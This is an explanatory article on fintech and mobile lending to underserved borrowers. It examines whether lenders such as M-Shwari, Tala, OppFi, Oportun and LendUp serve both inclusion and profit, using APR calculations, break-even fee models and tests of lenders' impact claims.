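# Fintech lending for financial inclusion and for profit: how to tell whether a lender serves both

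## Who the underserved are and why automated lending reached them

Fintech lenders use software for most of the work of taking applications, deciding on them and collecting repayments, usually over a phone or a website. They spread during the 2010s alongside the policy aim of financial inclusion, which means getting people to have and use formal accounts, savings, payments and credit. Many of these companies say they serve both that aim and their shareholders, because algorithms let them lend profitably to people banks turn away. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor households, made a similar promise a generation earlier.

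An underserved borrower is someone banks refuse, or serve only at high cost, because of a low income, a poor credit record or no credit record. These borrowers' circumstances differ, and a lender that can help some of them may be unable to help the rest.

### No account, no record, a bad record

The best count of adults without an account comes from the Global Findex, a World Bank survey of how adults use financial services. Nearly 80 percent of adults worldwide now have an account, up from 50 percent in 2011, but 1.3 billion still have none, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025). About 900 million of those without an account own a mobile phone, and 530 million own a smartphone, but phone lenders cannot directly reach the remaining 400 million or so who have no phone. In the United States, 6 percent of all adults and 21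 percent of those with incomes under $25,000 were unbanked in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026).

Having an account also doesn't mean having credit. The Atlantic Council's *A three billion person inclusive growth challenge for financial leaders* (2026) reports that only 24 percent of adults in low- and middle-income economies borrowed from a formal provider in the year before the Findex survey. The three billion in the title are all the people who could make more use of formal finance, including many who may not want a loan. Borrowing is common, though. Nairametrics' *World Bank* (2025), a Nigerian news summary of the survey, reports that 31 percent of adults borrowed from family or friends, and that 21 percent borrowed only from them.

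Other people have an account but too little credit history for a conventional credit score to be reliable. Lenders call them thin-file borrowers. In December 2020, the date of the latest official American count, 7.0 million adults (2.7 percent) had no credit record at all. Another 9.8 percent, about 25 million, had a record that a standard model could not score because it showed too few accounts or no recent activity. These figures come from Kambara (2025), *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The widely cited figure of 26 million "credit invisible" Americans comes from the bureau's earlier count of 25.9 million adults with no record in 2010. The bureau has since revised that count to 13.5 million, because the old data left out people whose files held only deferred student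 loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

Another group has credit records damaged by missed payments, defaults or bankruptcy. In the United States, this is by far the largest group. Staff calculations in the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) put 63 million adults in the subprime band, with scores below 620, and another 38 million in the near-prime band just above it. This group is also the hardest for an outsider to judge, because banks are right to refuse some of these people, while others have low scores and short histories but would very probably repay. Some researchers call the latter "invisible primes".

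The Federal Reserve found in its household survey that one-third of Americans who applied for credit in 2025 got nothing or less than they asked for, and that 7 percent of all adults used a payday loan, a pawn loan or something similar.

### Why banks leave them out

Checking an applicant by hand takes about as much work for a small loan as for a large one, but a small loan earns little to pay for that work. The Federal Reserve calculates that a $500 loan repaid in three monthly instalments at 36 percent a year brings in $30.30 of interest, and the lender has to cover both the checking and any defaults out of that.

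A bank could in principle cover its costs by charging more, so cost alone would not explain why it refuses a borrower. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) is the classic account of why a bank may not raise its rate. In a made-up example, two traders each want to borrow $100 to buy stock, and the lender cannot tell them apart. One is careful and will certainly sell the stock for $125. The other is a gambler who has a three in four chance of selling it for $135, and otherwise loses everything and repays nothing.

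- At 20 percent interest both apply, since each can come out ahead. The lender gets $120 from the careful trader and, on average, $90 from the gambler. That is $105 per loan, a gain of $5.
- At 30 percent the careful trader would owe $130 on stock worth $125, and drops out. The gambler stays, because the loss in a bad year falls on the lender. The lender now gets three-quarters of $130, or $97.50, and loses money on every loan.

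Economists call this adverse selection, because a higher interest rate drives away safer borrowers and keeps riskier ones. The lender does better to hold its rate down and turn away some applicants, including some who would pay more, a practice called credit rationing. In a later paper, *Macro-economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing*, Stiglitz and Weiss restated their first result as a claim that banks might leave rates unchanged even when demand for loans exceeds supply.

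In *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, Stiglitz (1995) acknowledged later work showing that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs can sell shares in their projects instead of borrowing. That objection seems weaker for underserved borrowers, since someone who needs $50 until payday has no shares to sell.

The outcome in the example depends on the lender not knowing which trader is careful. If it knew, it could offer that trader a rate worth accepting and refuse the other. It could also charge each borrower a rate that rises with predicted risk, which is known as risk-based pricing.

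### What changed

Automated lenders addressed both obstacles by using software to make each lending decision cheap and new kinds of data to inform it. Phones and websites removed the need for a branch. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) uses a common description of such credit as "instant, automated and remote".

Alternative data means information, other than credit history, that a lender uses to score applicants. The Federal Reserve divides it into financial and non-financial kinds. Financial data describes money going in and out of an account, such as deposits, overdrafts, rent and utility bills. Much of it substitutes for something in an ordinary credit file. For example, overdraft history is roughly equivalent to payment history, and the age of a bank account to the length of a credit record. Non-financial data includes education,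 type of smartphone, location and online behaviour. In poorer countries the most common source is the phone. Robinson and colleagues list lenders that score people on their mobile money transactions (payments made from an account held with the phone company) or on how much airtime they have bought, and one that scores farmers on crop production.

The Federal Reserve considers financial data more promising than non-financial data because a lender can explain why an overdraft bears on repayment, while a pattern in non-financial data may predict default for no obvious reason. It also cautions that many models using such data have not yet been through a full business cycle, so nobody knows how well they will predict default in a recession.

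Banks can use the same tools. Some American banks have begun to make small loans based partly or wholly on account data, according to the Federal Reserve, and such data can also help a bank take a "second look" at applicants. But more data does not by itself widen lending. Indian banks can draw on tax filings, utility payments and e-commerce records, yet the share of new businesses entering formal credit fell from 52 percent in 2022-23 to 42 percent in 2025-26, according to central bank figures in Business Standard's *Inclusive lending* (2026). The editorial attributes the fall to lending models that still depend on collateral, financial statements and formal credit histories.

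### One loan from start to finish

The first digital credit loan was made in Kenya in 2012, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*. The best-known product is M-Shwari, a joint venture of the phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa. A market trader might borrow $40, about the average M-Shwari loan.

1. **Data.** The trader fills in no income statement. Safaricom already holds a record of the trader's mobile money use.
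2. **Decision.** A scoring model turns that record into a prediction of repayment, based on how earlier customers with similar records behaved. Software compares the score with the lender's cut-off and approves or refuses, with no loan officer involved.
3. **Payout.** The $40 arrives in the trader's mobile money account at once.
4. **Collection.** The trader owes $43 within 30 days, the extra $3 being a fee of 7.5 percent. If the money does not come, the lender extends the loan for another 30 days and adds the fee again, which brings the debt to about $46. After 120 days without repayment it reports the trader to a credit bureau, and a failed $40 loan can then stand in the way of the next one.

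Other lenders collect differently. Kutchova, a similar product in Malawi, takes late repayments directly from the borrower's mobile money account and adds 12.5 percent for every 15 days of delay, up to three times. Robinson and colleagues report that some airtime lenders deactivate a defaulter's phone number.

A "pay in four" purchase at an American checkout works the same way, with more safeguards for the lender. The Federal Reserve's *What is Buy Now, Pay Later?* says the lender runs a soft credit check, which doesn't affect the shopper's score, and then applies its own model. The lender also checks that the linked bank account or card holds enough to pay off the loan, takes a quarter of the price at once and collects three more payments automatically, two weeks apart. First loans are small, and customers who repay become eligible for larger ones. This is another way to lend to people without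 a credit record, because the lender risks very little while it learns about a new customer.

### The main kinds of lender

Mobile instant credit means small, short-term, automatically approved loans through a mobile phone, used mostly for consumption. Phone companies and banks offer these loans jointly, as with M-Shwari, and independent apps such as Tala offer them too. Online instalment loans are larger and run for months or years. Buy now, pay later splits the price of a purchase into payments, and its pay-in-four form charges no interest. Shops cover much of the cost by paying the lender fees of 5 to 8 percent, compared with the 2 to 3 percent a card company would charge, according to research cited by Acree, Barnes and colleagues (2026) in *“Buy Now, Pay Later” Beyond “Pay in 4”*. They estimate that six large companies issued $156.7 billion of such credit in the United States in 2025,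 half of it pay-in-four and the rest instalment loans of other lengths, some with interest.

The last kind, a loan made through a partner bank, is more a legal arrangement than a separate product. The fintech company typically finds and scores the customer, while a licensed bank makes the loan and may then sell it. In 2025, for example, PayPal bought $1.3 billion of interest-bearing instalment loans that a partner institution had made to American consumers.

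The table gives typical terms. Those from Robinson and colleagues date from about 2022. The pay-in-four figures come from the CFPB's *The Buy Now, Pay Later Market* (2025) and describe 2023.

| Kind | Example | Amount | Term | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile instant credit | M-Shwari (Kenya) | $1–100 | up to 30 days | 7.5% fee per month | Robinson and colleagues |
| Mobile instant credit | Tala (several countries) | $10–500 | 21–90 days | 5–15% fee | Robinson and colleagues |
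| Online instalment loan | Affirm (US) | up to $30,000 | up to 5 years | up to 36% a year | Acree and colleagues |
| Buy now, pay later | Pay in four (US) | $135 on average | six weeks | no interest; late fees at most lenders | CFPB |
| Through a partner bank | Facio (Brazil) | up to 30% of net salary | until next payday | 1.9% flat fee | Robinson and colleagues |

These lenders have grown quickly, but it is less clear how far they have reached the underserved. M-Shwari alone made 17 million loans in 2020. In the studies that Robinson and colleagues reviewed, borrowers averaged between 10.8 and 14.2 years of schooling, in countries where the national average was often below seven. Only 1 percent of adults in low- and middle-income economies, and 3 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa, had borrowed by phone without also borrowing from a formal source such as a bank or a mobile money account, according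 to Findex figures quoted by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Findex counts phone loans made through mobile money accounts as formal borrowing, so the 1 percent understates phone borrowing as a whole.

### Putting prices on one scale

A monthly fee, a flat fee and a yearly rate are hard to compare as they stand. The annual percentage rate, or APR, puts them on one scale: it is the yearly cost of a loan, with interest and the fees that the law counts, as a percentage of the amount borrowed. For a loan repaid all at once, the sum is

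APR = (cost ÷ amount borrowed) × (number of such periods in a year).

M-Shwari charges $3 on a $40 loan for a month, or 7.5 percent. Multiplying by twelve gives a yearly rate of 90 percent. Some writers compound the fee instead, as if the borrower rolled over the debt and its fees every month for a year. Since 1.075 to the twelfth power is about 2.38, that gives 138 percent. Robinson and colleagues put M-Shwari's yearly cost at "well over 100% APR", which fits only the compounded figure. So it is worth checking that two lenders' rates were calculated the same way before comparing them.

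The APR on an instalment loan is based on the average balance, because the debt shrinks as the borrower repays. The $500 loan mentioned earlier costs $30.30 over three months, and the borrower owes only about $337 on average over that time. The cost is 9 percent of that average balance for three months, so the APR is 36 percent. Using the original $500 would give 6 percent for three months, or 24 percent a year, which is too low.

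Small charges on short loans can produce very high APRs. A two-week American payday loan has an APR of nearly 400 percent. APR can also leave out costs that borrowers pay. Pay-in-four loans count as 0 percent APR, but the CFPB found that 4.1 percent of those from lenders with late fees incurred one in 2023, at an average of about $10.

### Two aims in one loan

A lender has a dual mandate, or double bottom line, when its stated aims are to widen access to finance and to earn a commercial return. The argument for combining the two is that if banks refuse good borrowers because checking them costs too much and reveals too little, a lender that can learn more about them at lower cost can profit by lending to them.

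A lender can also profit from borrowers who repay late. Robinson and colleagues report that 15 percent of loans on Kutchova, the Malawian product, ended in default, but the business still made money because so many borrowers repaid late and paid the penalties. Such a lender's count of new customers and its accounts would both look good, but neither would show whether the loans left borrowers better off. Anyone judging a dual mandate has to find that out separately.

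## What lenders claim and how to make the claim testable

Lenders with a dual mandate tell the public that their loans do good and tell investors that the same loans are profitable, and they often base both claims on the same facts.

### What lenders tell the public

Lenders most often justify their business by saying it gives people access to credit. OppFi, an American company that arranges online instalment loans through partner banks, states its mission as "safe, simple and more affordable credit access" for 48 million Americans who lack traditional options. It gets that number by multiplying 19.0 million underbanked households (those that have a bank account but also use services such as payday loans) by the average household size of 2.51. So the 48 million includes children, as well as adults who don't want a loan.

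Lenders also claim to be cheaper than the alternatives. In a letter to American bank regulators, OppFi (2026) argues that its customers would otherwise turn to payday lenders, pawn shops and tribal lenders, which generally charge more than twice its rates. That looks about right for payday loans, which have APRs of nearly 400 percent. OppFi's own example loans have an APR of 160 percent, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group that opposes OppFi. But the cost in dollars also depends on how long the debt lasts. A payday loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, while OppFi's example of $2,000 repaid over nine months costs about $78 per $100. A borrower who would repay a payday loan within ten weeks would pay less than with the OppFi loan, unless they also repaid OppFi early, which it allows without a penalty.

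Many lenders also say that their loans build a credit record. OppFi reports every payment to all three major American credit bureaus, which helps borrowers who pay on time and hurts those who don't. The National Consumer Law Center expects the reporting to hurt far more borrowers than it helps. OppFi says it eventually writes off 20 to 25 percent of the money it lends. The advocates' figure of more than 55 percent appears to be the same loss stated per year, since the average loan lasts about four months. To settle the credit-building claim, OppFi would have to show how many borrowers' scores rose and how many fell, which neither loss figure reveals.

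Lenders also justify their loans by what people do with the money. OppFi calls its loans a bridge for people who might otherwise lose a car, a job or a home. It surveyed 435 customers for its *2025 Social Impact Report*. Of these, 39 percent wanted help with bills, groceries, rent or repairs, and 31 percent wanted to pay off other debts, mostly payday and other high-interest loans. Tala, the lending app, puts more emphasis on small business. In the customer survey behind Tala's *A Shared Journey* (2025), 34 percent of respondents in Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines had borrowed for a business, and 87 percent of those reported higher earnings.

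### What they tell investors

Lenders describe the same people to investors as a market. Quartr's *OppFi (OPFI) Investor presentation summary* (2026) lists the 48 million underbanked Americans as part of OppFi's "addressable market". Optasia, a Dubai company, runs automated small loans and airtime advances for phone companies and banks in 38 countries. In *AI-powered lender Optasia targets SA’s underbanked* (Moyo, 2026), Optasia's chief executive says that 15 to 20 million South Africans are unbanked or nearly so, and sees them as a chance to grow.

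The yields can be high. On the call for Optasia's *FY2025 Financial Results* (2026), the chief executive described the company as "a champion of financial inclusion" and reported that revenue had risen 76 percent to $265 million. Optasia earned 4.8 cents each time it lent a dollar, against a default rate of 1.2 percent. If it lends the same dollar twelve times a year, it earns about 58 cents.

Investors also like a market with little competition, and the same evidence can support both the social and the business argument. If applicants agree, OppFi checks whether they can get a loan from several lenders with lower rates. In 2025 fewer than 15 percent of those checked matched with one, and fewer than 2 percent ended up with a cheaper loan. OppFi concludes that most of its customers have no better option. The results are fair evidence of need, though the check covers only lenders in the scheme.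 They also suggest that OppFi has few rivals for these customers, which would give it less reason to pass its savings on to them. Optasia told investors that it was developing different prices for different customer segments, which could mean lower fees for safer borrowers or higher fees for people who can't borrow elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "doing well by doing good"

The phrase can describe three different commitments. Suppose a lender collects $1 million a year in late fees and could halve that amount by texting borrowers the day before a payment is due.

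- Profit and benefit rise together. The lender sends the texts because it expects people who pay on time to default less and borrow again, and expects this to earn back more than the lost $500,000.
- The lender seeks profit within a social limit. It has a rule, such as a maximum APR or one late fee per loan, and makes as much money as it can inside that rule. It sends the texts only if the rule requires them or they pay for themselves.
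- The lender gives up some profit for benefit. It sends the texts knowing that they will cost it, say, a net $300,000 a year.

Let P be the lender's profit and B the borrowers' benefit, both in dollars. A lender that believes the two rise together can maximise P alone. A lender with a social limit maximises P subject to B ≥ b, where b is a minimum it has set, or subject to a price cap used as a proxy for that minimum. A lender willing to give up profit maximises P + wB, where w is the profit it will give up for each extra dollar of benefit. If the texts save borrowers $500,000 and cost the lender $300,000, it sends them when w is above 0.6.

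In most public statements, lenders in effect claim that profit and benefit to borrowers rise together. There is a serious argument for this where banks refuse people who would repay, and a profitable lender can raise far more money than donors would give. But the claim doesn't commit the lender to anything when profit and benefit conflict, as they did at Kutchova in Malawi, where late payers were profitable. A limit, such as a maximum interest rate, is easier for outsiders to check, but the lender can change it. On the *OPRT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, managers of Oportun, an American lender to people with little or poor credit history, said they were exploring a return to rates above 36 percent for some riskier borrowers, and presented this as good for both returns and inclusion.

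Managers who sincerely want both inclusion and profit can still fail to achieve them. *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line* (Karlan, Osman and Zinman, 2018) reports an experiment with two for-profit Philippine banks that hoped to lend to more poor business owners without losing money. The banks added ten questions about household poverty to their loan applications. In ten randomly chosen branches, trainers told loan officers that the questions would help them find poor applicants, that this was part of the bank's mission, and that poverty did not predict default after accounting for an applicant's other answers. In the other ten branches, trainers called the questions "additional household information".

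Over two years, only about one in 45 of the average loan officer's applicants was poor, and the mission training did not clearly raise that share. Applicants at branches that received the training had incomes roughly 40 percent higher than those at other branches, and their default rate was 3.4 percentage points higher. With only 27 loan officers, these estimates are rough, especially the one for defaults. The banks paid bonuses for new loans and timely repayment but not for reaching the poor, which probably explains part of the result. Karlan and colleagues point out that profit is easier to measure than a client's poverty or benefit from a loan. That is a reason to measure the social aim too, but the figures lenders usually publish do this badly.

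### What the usual measures leave out

A running total of customers served can never fall, and it includes people whose loans harmed them. OppFi reports more than 1.6 million customers since it began, about 199,000 of them new in 2025. Optasia's size depends on whom it counts. Nearly 900 million people could use its services, 432 million did in 2025, and about 130 million do each month. None of these totals shows how many people could have borrowed elsewhere. About half of the borrowers in Tala's survey said they had no earlier access to a similar loan, which suggests the other half did.

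Satisfaction scores have a different problem, because they come from people who got a loan and stayed in touch. Tala's survey is more careful than many. An outside firm, 60 Decibels, picked borrowers at random and interviewed 847 by phone, and 82 percent said Tala had improved their quality of life. But the firm surveyed only repeat customers, and someone whose first loan went badly is less likely to be one. If repeat customers were 60 percent of everyone who ever borrowed, the share of all borrowers who felt better off could be anywhere from 49 percent (if none of the others did) to 89 percent (if all of them did). The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many borrowers' lives would have improved without a loan.

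Repeat borrowing is ambiguous as well. Woman.ph's *Tala's Global Impact And Growth* presents a 94 percent repeat rate in the Philippines as customer loyalty. Tala's 3.6 million customers there have taken 23.6 million loans, or between six and seven each on average. A high repeat rate could mean that customers find the loans useful, or that repaying one loan leaves them short before the next payday.

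### Working out "interest saved"

Oportun (2026) states that it has lent more than $22.2 billion and saved its members more than $2.5 billion in interest and fees. In an earlier letter to a US bank regulator, Oportun said it calculated its savings total with a model that compared its loans with widely available alternatives. The total therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the model includes.

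Financial Health Network's *True Cost of a Loan* (2023), commissioned by Oportun, compares the total cost of borrowing from Oportun with the cost of alternatives. The researchers used Oportun's data to construct typical borrowers, estimated what each could afford to repay, and added up interest, fees and any reborrowing until the debt was repaid. A $500 loan cost $96 from Oportun, $270 from a local instalment lender, $361 from a payday lender, and $1,864 when secured by the borrower's car. The headline result, that alternatives could cost eight times as much, is a simple average across three loan sizes and up to six products, regardless of how many people use each one. The comparison leaves out credit union loans and the option of not borrowing.

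The averages also hide large differences between borrowers. For one hypothetical customer with enough spare income to repay after a month, the loan secured on a car cost only $102, almost the same as Oportun's.

The table below shows a hypothetical lender that makes 100,000 loans of $500, each costing the borrower $96. The payday price comes from the Financial Health Network. The credit union price is based on an assumed APR of 18 percent over one year.

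| What borrowers would have done instead | Cost of that | "Saved" per loan | "Saved" in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take a payday loan | $361 | $265 | $26.5 million |
| All take a credit union loan | $48 | −$48 | −$4.8 million |
| None borrow | $0 | −$96 | −$9.6 million |
| 40% payday, 20% credit union, 40% don't borrow | $154 on average | $58 | $5.8 million |

For the mixed group, the saving is about a fifth of what the lender would report if it compared every loan with a payday loan. If the only alternatives were a payday loan and not borrowing, the total saving would be positive as long as more than 27 percent of borrowers (96 ÷ 361) would have taken the payday loan.

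Counting "not borrowing" as free is sometimes unfair to the lender. OppFi cites a survey in which people who lost access to loans after Illinois capped rates at 36 percent described late fees, skipped appointments and utility shutoffs. The loan was worth its price for someone facing more than $96 of such costs, but probably not for someone whose purchase could have waited.

Comparing totals from different years can also show whether savings have kept pace with lending. When it announced the 2023 study, Oportun reported $15.5 billion lent and $2.3 billion saved, or about 15 cents saved per dollar lent. Since then its total lending has grown by $6.7 billion and its reported savings by only about $0.2 billion, or 3 cents per dollar. A change in the model or in the mix of loans might explain the drop, but an outsider can't tell from the totals.

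### Four tests

To test a lender's claim, someone has to decide in advance which figure would disprove it and find out who has that figure.

| Test | Figure that would count | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of new borrowers whom no cheaper lender would have approved | The lender (applications) and credit bureaus (other loans and refusals) |
| Price | Everything borrowers paid, including late fees and renewals, compared with what similar people paid elsewhere | The lender (payments) and credit bureaus or banks (other borrowing) |
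| Benefit to borrowers | Difference in missed bills, overdrafts or income between similar people who did and didn't get the loan | The lender (scores and cut-off), with bureaus, banks or surveys for what happened next |
| Persistence under pressure | The figures for reach, price and benefit, year by year, through at least one bad year | The board, investors and regulators |

Benefit is the hardest claim to test because it depends on what would have happened to the borrower without the loan, which nobody can observe for any one person. A lender can estimate the benefit by comparing applicants just above its approval cutoff with those just below, since the two groups are much alike. It can also approve some applicants near the cutoff at random. Either way, it has to keep track of the people it refused, and most impact reports don't include them.

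OppFi already collects some of the data it would need to test its claims. It surveys customers about their financial health at approval, 120 days later, when they pay off the loan, one to two years after that, and when they fall behind. In its impact report, it publishes only a comparison between its customers and the national average. Results for each stage would be more useful, though an improvement wouldn't prove that the loans helped, because people often apply at a low point and some would recover without a loan.

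Persistence matters because a lender can do well on reach, price and benefit while funding is cheap, then change course when investors want more profit. A board that can point to a time when it chose the less profitable option, and say how much that cost, has better evidence than any mission statement that it is willing to give up profit.

### LendUp's ladder

LendUp, a California online lender, began in 2012 as an alternative to payday loans, with investors including Google Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins. It made borrowers a promise that was unusually easy to test. Those who repaid on time and took free online courses earned points and climbed the "LendUp Ladder" from Silver to Gold, Platinum and Prime. Each step was supposed to bring the chance of larger loans, lower rates or more time to repay, and at the top two levels LendUp would report payments to credit bureaus.

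The CFPB found in its *Consent Order* (2016) that LendUp had advertised all its loans nationwide but had offered no Platinum or Prime loans outside California until 2015. It also found that LendUp had reported nothing to the credit bureaus until at least February 2014, had understated some APRs, and had taken back a discount when borrowers extended their loans, without warning them beforehand. LendUp neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to set aside $1.83 million for about 50,000 customers and pay a $1.8 million penalty.

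The bureau sued again in September 2021. Its investigators had found that 140,000 repeat borrowers paid the same or higher rates after moving up a level, and that LendUp cut the maximum loan for many of them, even at the top of the ladder. LendUp settled in December, so no court ruled on these allegations. According to the CFPB's *LendUp Loans, LLC*, the settlement barred the company from lending and required it to repay customers $40.5 million, but suspended the repayment because LendUp couldn't pay. The CFPB later sent $39.8 million from its own victims' relief fund to 118,101 borrowers, an average of about $337 each (CFPB, 2024).

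LendUp could have published good figures for customers served and repeat borrowing throughout this period, but checking the ladder required comparing the rates on each customer's first, second and later loans. A lender has those records and a regulator can demand them, but a customer sees only their own.

Similar promises are still common. The Philippine Herald's *Tala Launches Grow With Tala* describes a scheme that offers Filipino borrowers a clear and reliable path to "credit growth". A borrower's credit limit can rise without loans getting cheaper, so a fair test would follow everyone who took a first loan in a given month, including those who dropped out, and record the limit, the fee and any missed payments on each later loan.

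## What a small loan costs to make

A lender has to recover three costs from its borrowers: the interest it pays on the money it lends, the expense of making and collecting each loan, and the loans that people don't repay. On small, short loans, these costs can justify an APR that looks outrageous. But a high APR can also include a large profit, so it helps to work out how much revenue a loan needs to cover its costs before looking at how much it brings in.

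### The break-even fee

Take a loan that the borrower repays all at once, with a single fee. Let L be the amount lent and F the fixed cost of making the loan, whatever its size. Let c be the cost of the lender's own funds over the period, as a share of the loan, and p the share of borrowers who default and pay back nothing. The lender spends L(1 + c) + F on each loan, and collects L(1 + fee) from the share 1 − p who repay. It breaks even when

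(1 − p) × L × (1 + fee) = L × (1 + c) + F.

Dividing both sides by L and by 1 − p gives

fee = (1 + c + F/L) ÷ (1 − p) − 1.

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $50 for a month. Funds cost it 1 percent, each loan costs $2 to handle, and 8 percent of borrowers default. It spends $5,000 on the loans, $50 on funds and $200 on handling, so it needs $5,250 back to break even. Only 92 people repay, so each has to pay $57.07, which is the $50 loan plus a fee of $7.07, or 14.1 percent. About $4.35 of the fee covers the eight defaults, $2.17 covers handling, and the rest covers funds.

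The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Loan for one month | Default rate | Handling cost | Break-even fee | As an APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8% | $2.00 | 14.1% | 170% |
| $500 | 8% | $2.00 | 10.2% | 123% |
| $50 | 4% | $2.00 | 9.4% | 113% |
| $50 | 8% | $0.50 | 10.9% | 130% |
| $50 | 4% | $0.50 | 6.3% | 75% |

So a lender could charge 170 percent a year on a $50 loan and make no profit. The formula slightly overstates the break-even fee, since most lenders recover something from defaulters. But it can also understate the fee, because it treats the default rate as fixed. If a higher fee drives away careful borrowers, as in Stiglitz and Weiss's example of the two traders, the default rate rises with the fee, and there may be no fee at which the lender breaks even.

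### Where automation can lower the price

Halving defaults lowers the break-even fee on the $50 loan by 4.7 percentage points, and cutting the handling cost by three-quarters lowers it by 3.3 points. Free funding would lower it by only 1.1 points.

Whether cheaper handling or fewer defaults lowers the break-even fee more depends on the size of the loan. At $10 the fee is 31.5 percent. Cheaper handling brings it down to 15.2 percent, while halving defaults only brings it down to 26.0 percent. At $500 handling costs hardly affect the fee, and halving defaults cuts it from 10.2 to 5.6 percent. With these numbers, the two improvements lower the fee equally at about $34. Cheaper handling therefore matters most for airtime advances and other tiny loans, and better prediction of defaults matters more as loans grow.

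By this measure, M-Shwari's 7.5 percent fee on a $40 loan seems to leave a fairly thin margin. If funds cost 1 percent of the loan and handling cost 50 cents, the lender would need a default rate below 5 percent to break even, ignoring late fees.

A lender can lower its default rate, though, either by getting better at predicting who will repay or by refusing everyone who looks doubtful. Both lower the break-even fee, but refusing more people does not improve access. And a lower cost leads to a lower price only if competition, a law or the lender's own policy brings the price down.

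### Losing money on first loans

Most lenders look at customer lifetime value, the total profit they expect from all of a customer's loans after the cost of finding that customer. Few try to break even on every loan.

A hypothetical lender charges 10 percent on one-month loans of $50. New customers default 15 percent of the time, and finding and checking each one costs $5. Returning customers default 4 percent of the time and cost 50 cents to serve. Funds again cost 1 percent.

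- On a first loan the lender spends $55.50 and collects $46.75 on average, so it loses $8.75.
- On each later loan it spends $51.00 and collects $52.80, so it earns $1.80.

The lender needs nearly five later loans per new customer to break even. Some people never repay the first loan, so the lender averages that many only if borrowers who repay come back at least 88 percent of the time. At a return rate of 80 percent, it loses about $3.50 on each new customer, and at 90 percent it earns about $1.40.

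A lender that expects new borrowers to return can charge them 10 percent and risk lending to people with no credit record. If it had to cover its costs on the first loan alone, it would need to charge them 30.6 percent. Expecting repeat business also gives it a reason to keep customers solvent and reasonably happy.

The lender earns the same from repeat borrowing whatever brings people back. Someone who borrows $50 every month for a year pays $60 in fees and is an excellent customer for the lender, but may end the year just as short of money. Bigger loans recover the early loss faster. At the same rates, a single $200 loan to a returning customer earns $8.70, almost the whole loss on the first loan, so the lender has a reason to raise limits quickly and to offer more money before the old debt is repaid. *The PLPA is Still Working* (Adams, Cowan and Miller, 2026) reproduces an email that OppFi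 sent to an Illinois woman who was still paying off a loan at almost 160 percent APR. The email offered to let her re-borrow what she had already repaid.

Retention can also crowd out new borrowers. Oportun made 80 percent of its lending in the third quarter of 2026 to returning customers, up from 70 percent a year earlier, as Byerly (2026) reports in *What Oportun Financial (OPRT) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Total lending rose 12 percent, so lending to new customers must have fallen by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Managers said the larger share of returning borrowers was one reason for lower losses. They are probably right, but favoring returning borrowers is also an easy way for a lender to improve its accounts while reaching fewer people. A board that wants to know which kind of retention it has could start by checking how long customers stay out of debt between loans and whether their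 balances shrink or grow.

### One lender's accounts

Oportun's loans run for much longer than a month. In an example from the small print of Oportun's *Financial results*, the borrower receives $3,000 and makes 52 fortnightly payments of $81, a total of $4,212, at an APR of 35.95 percent. For a lender like this, yearly flows are easier to compare than single fees. The yield is what borrowers pay in interest and fees over a year, as a share of the average amount they owe. The charge-off rate is the share of that average written off in the same year.

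Most of the second-quarter figures come from Oportun (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Byerly's account, and those for running costs and interest are based on the assumption that the average loan balance stayed near $2.65 billion.

| Per $100 of loans, at a yearly rate | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and fees from borrowers (yield) | $33.30 | $34.40 |
| Loans written off | $12.00 | $10.60 |
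| Running costs | $13.70 | $13.90 |
| Interest on Oportun's own borrowing | $6.40 | $6.20 |
| Left over | $1.20 | $3.70 |

Other income adds roughly $2, and changes in the estimated value of the loans subtract about $1. Profit before tax was therefore about $2.40 per $100 of loans in the second quarter and $5.30 in the third. If Oportun had given up all of its third-quarter profit, it could have cut its yield from about 34 percent to about 29 percent, so most of what its borrowers pay goes to costs.

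Shareholders can still earn a high return from a thin margin. Oportun borrows most of the money it lends, and at the end of June its shareholders had only about 15 cents in the business for every dollar of loans. Small changes in the margin therefore cause large changes in return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money), which rose from 9 percent in the second quarter to 21.6 percent in the third.

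Running costs are Oportun's largest expense, ahead of bad debts, which is a bit surprising for a company that uses software to decide on loans. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $90 million of running costs in the second quarter, including $32.3 million for technology and facilities, $24.5 million for staff and $17.6 million for sales and marketing. Software makes each decision cheap, but the company still has to build the software and find customers.

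Oportun put its customer acquisition cost at $127. A three-month $500 loan at 36 percent earns $30.30 in interest, less than a quarter of that cost. On a $3,000 loan, $127 is about 4 percent of the amount lent. This partly explains why Oportun typically lends returning customers $2,500 to $9,500, and why a lender that wants to stay below 36 percent tends to move away from very small loans.

### Cost or market power

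Accounts like these can show that a price covers costs, but not that the costs are as low as they could be or that the lender would cut its price if they fell. Judging that requires looking at market power, which is a lender's ability to charge more than a loan costs to make without losing too many customers.

How far a lender can go depends on how borrowers respond to price. Suppose a 1 percent rise in the fee (from 10 to 10.1 percent, say) cuts borrowing by e percent. If defaults don't change, the most profitable fee is the break-even fee multiplied by e ÷ (e − 1). For the $50 loan with a break-even fee of 14.1 percent:

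- If borrowers are quick to leave and e is 5, the most profitable fee is 17.7 percent.
- If they are slow to leave and e is 2, it is 28.3 percent.

If e is 1 or less, the lender gains from raising the fee until borrowers do start to leave.

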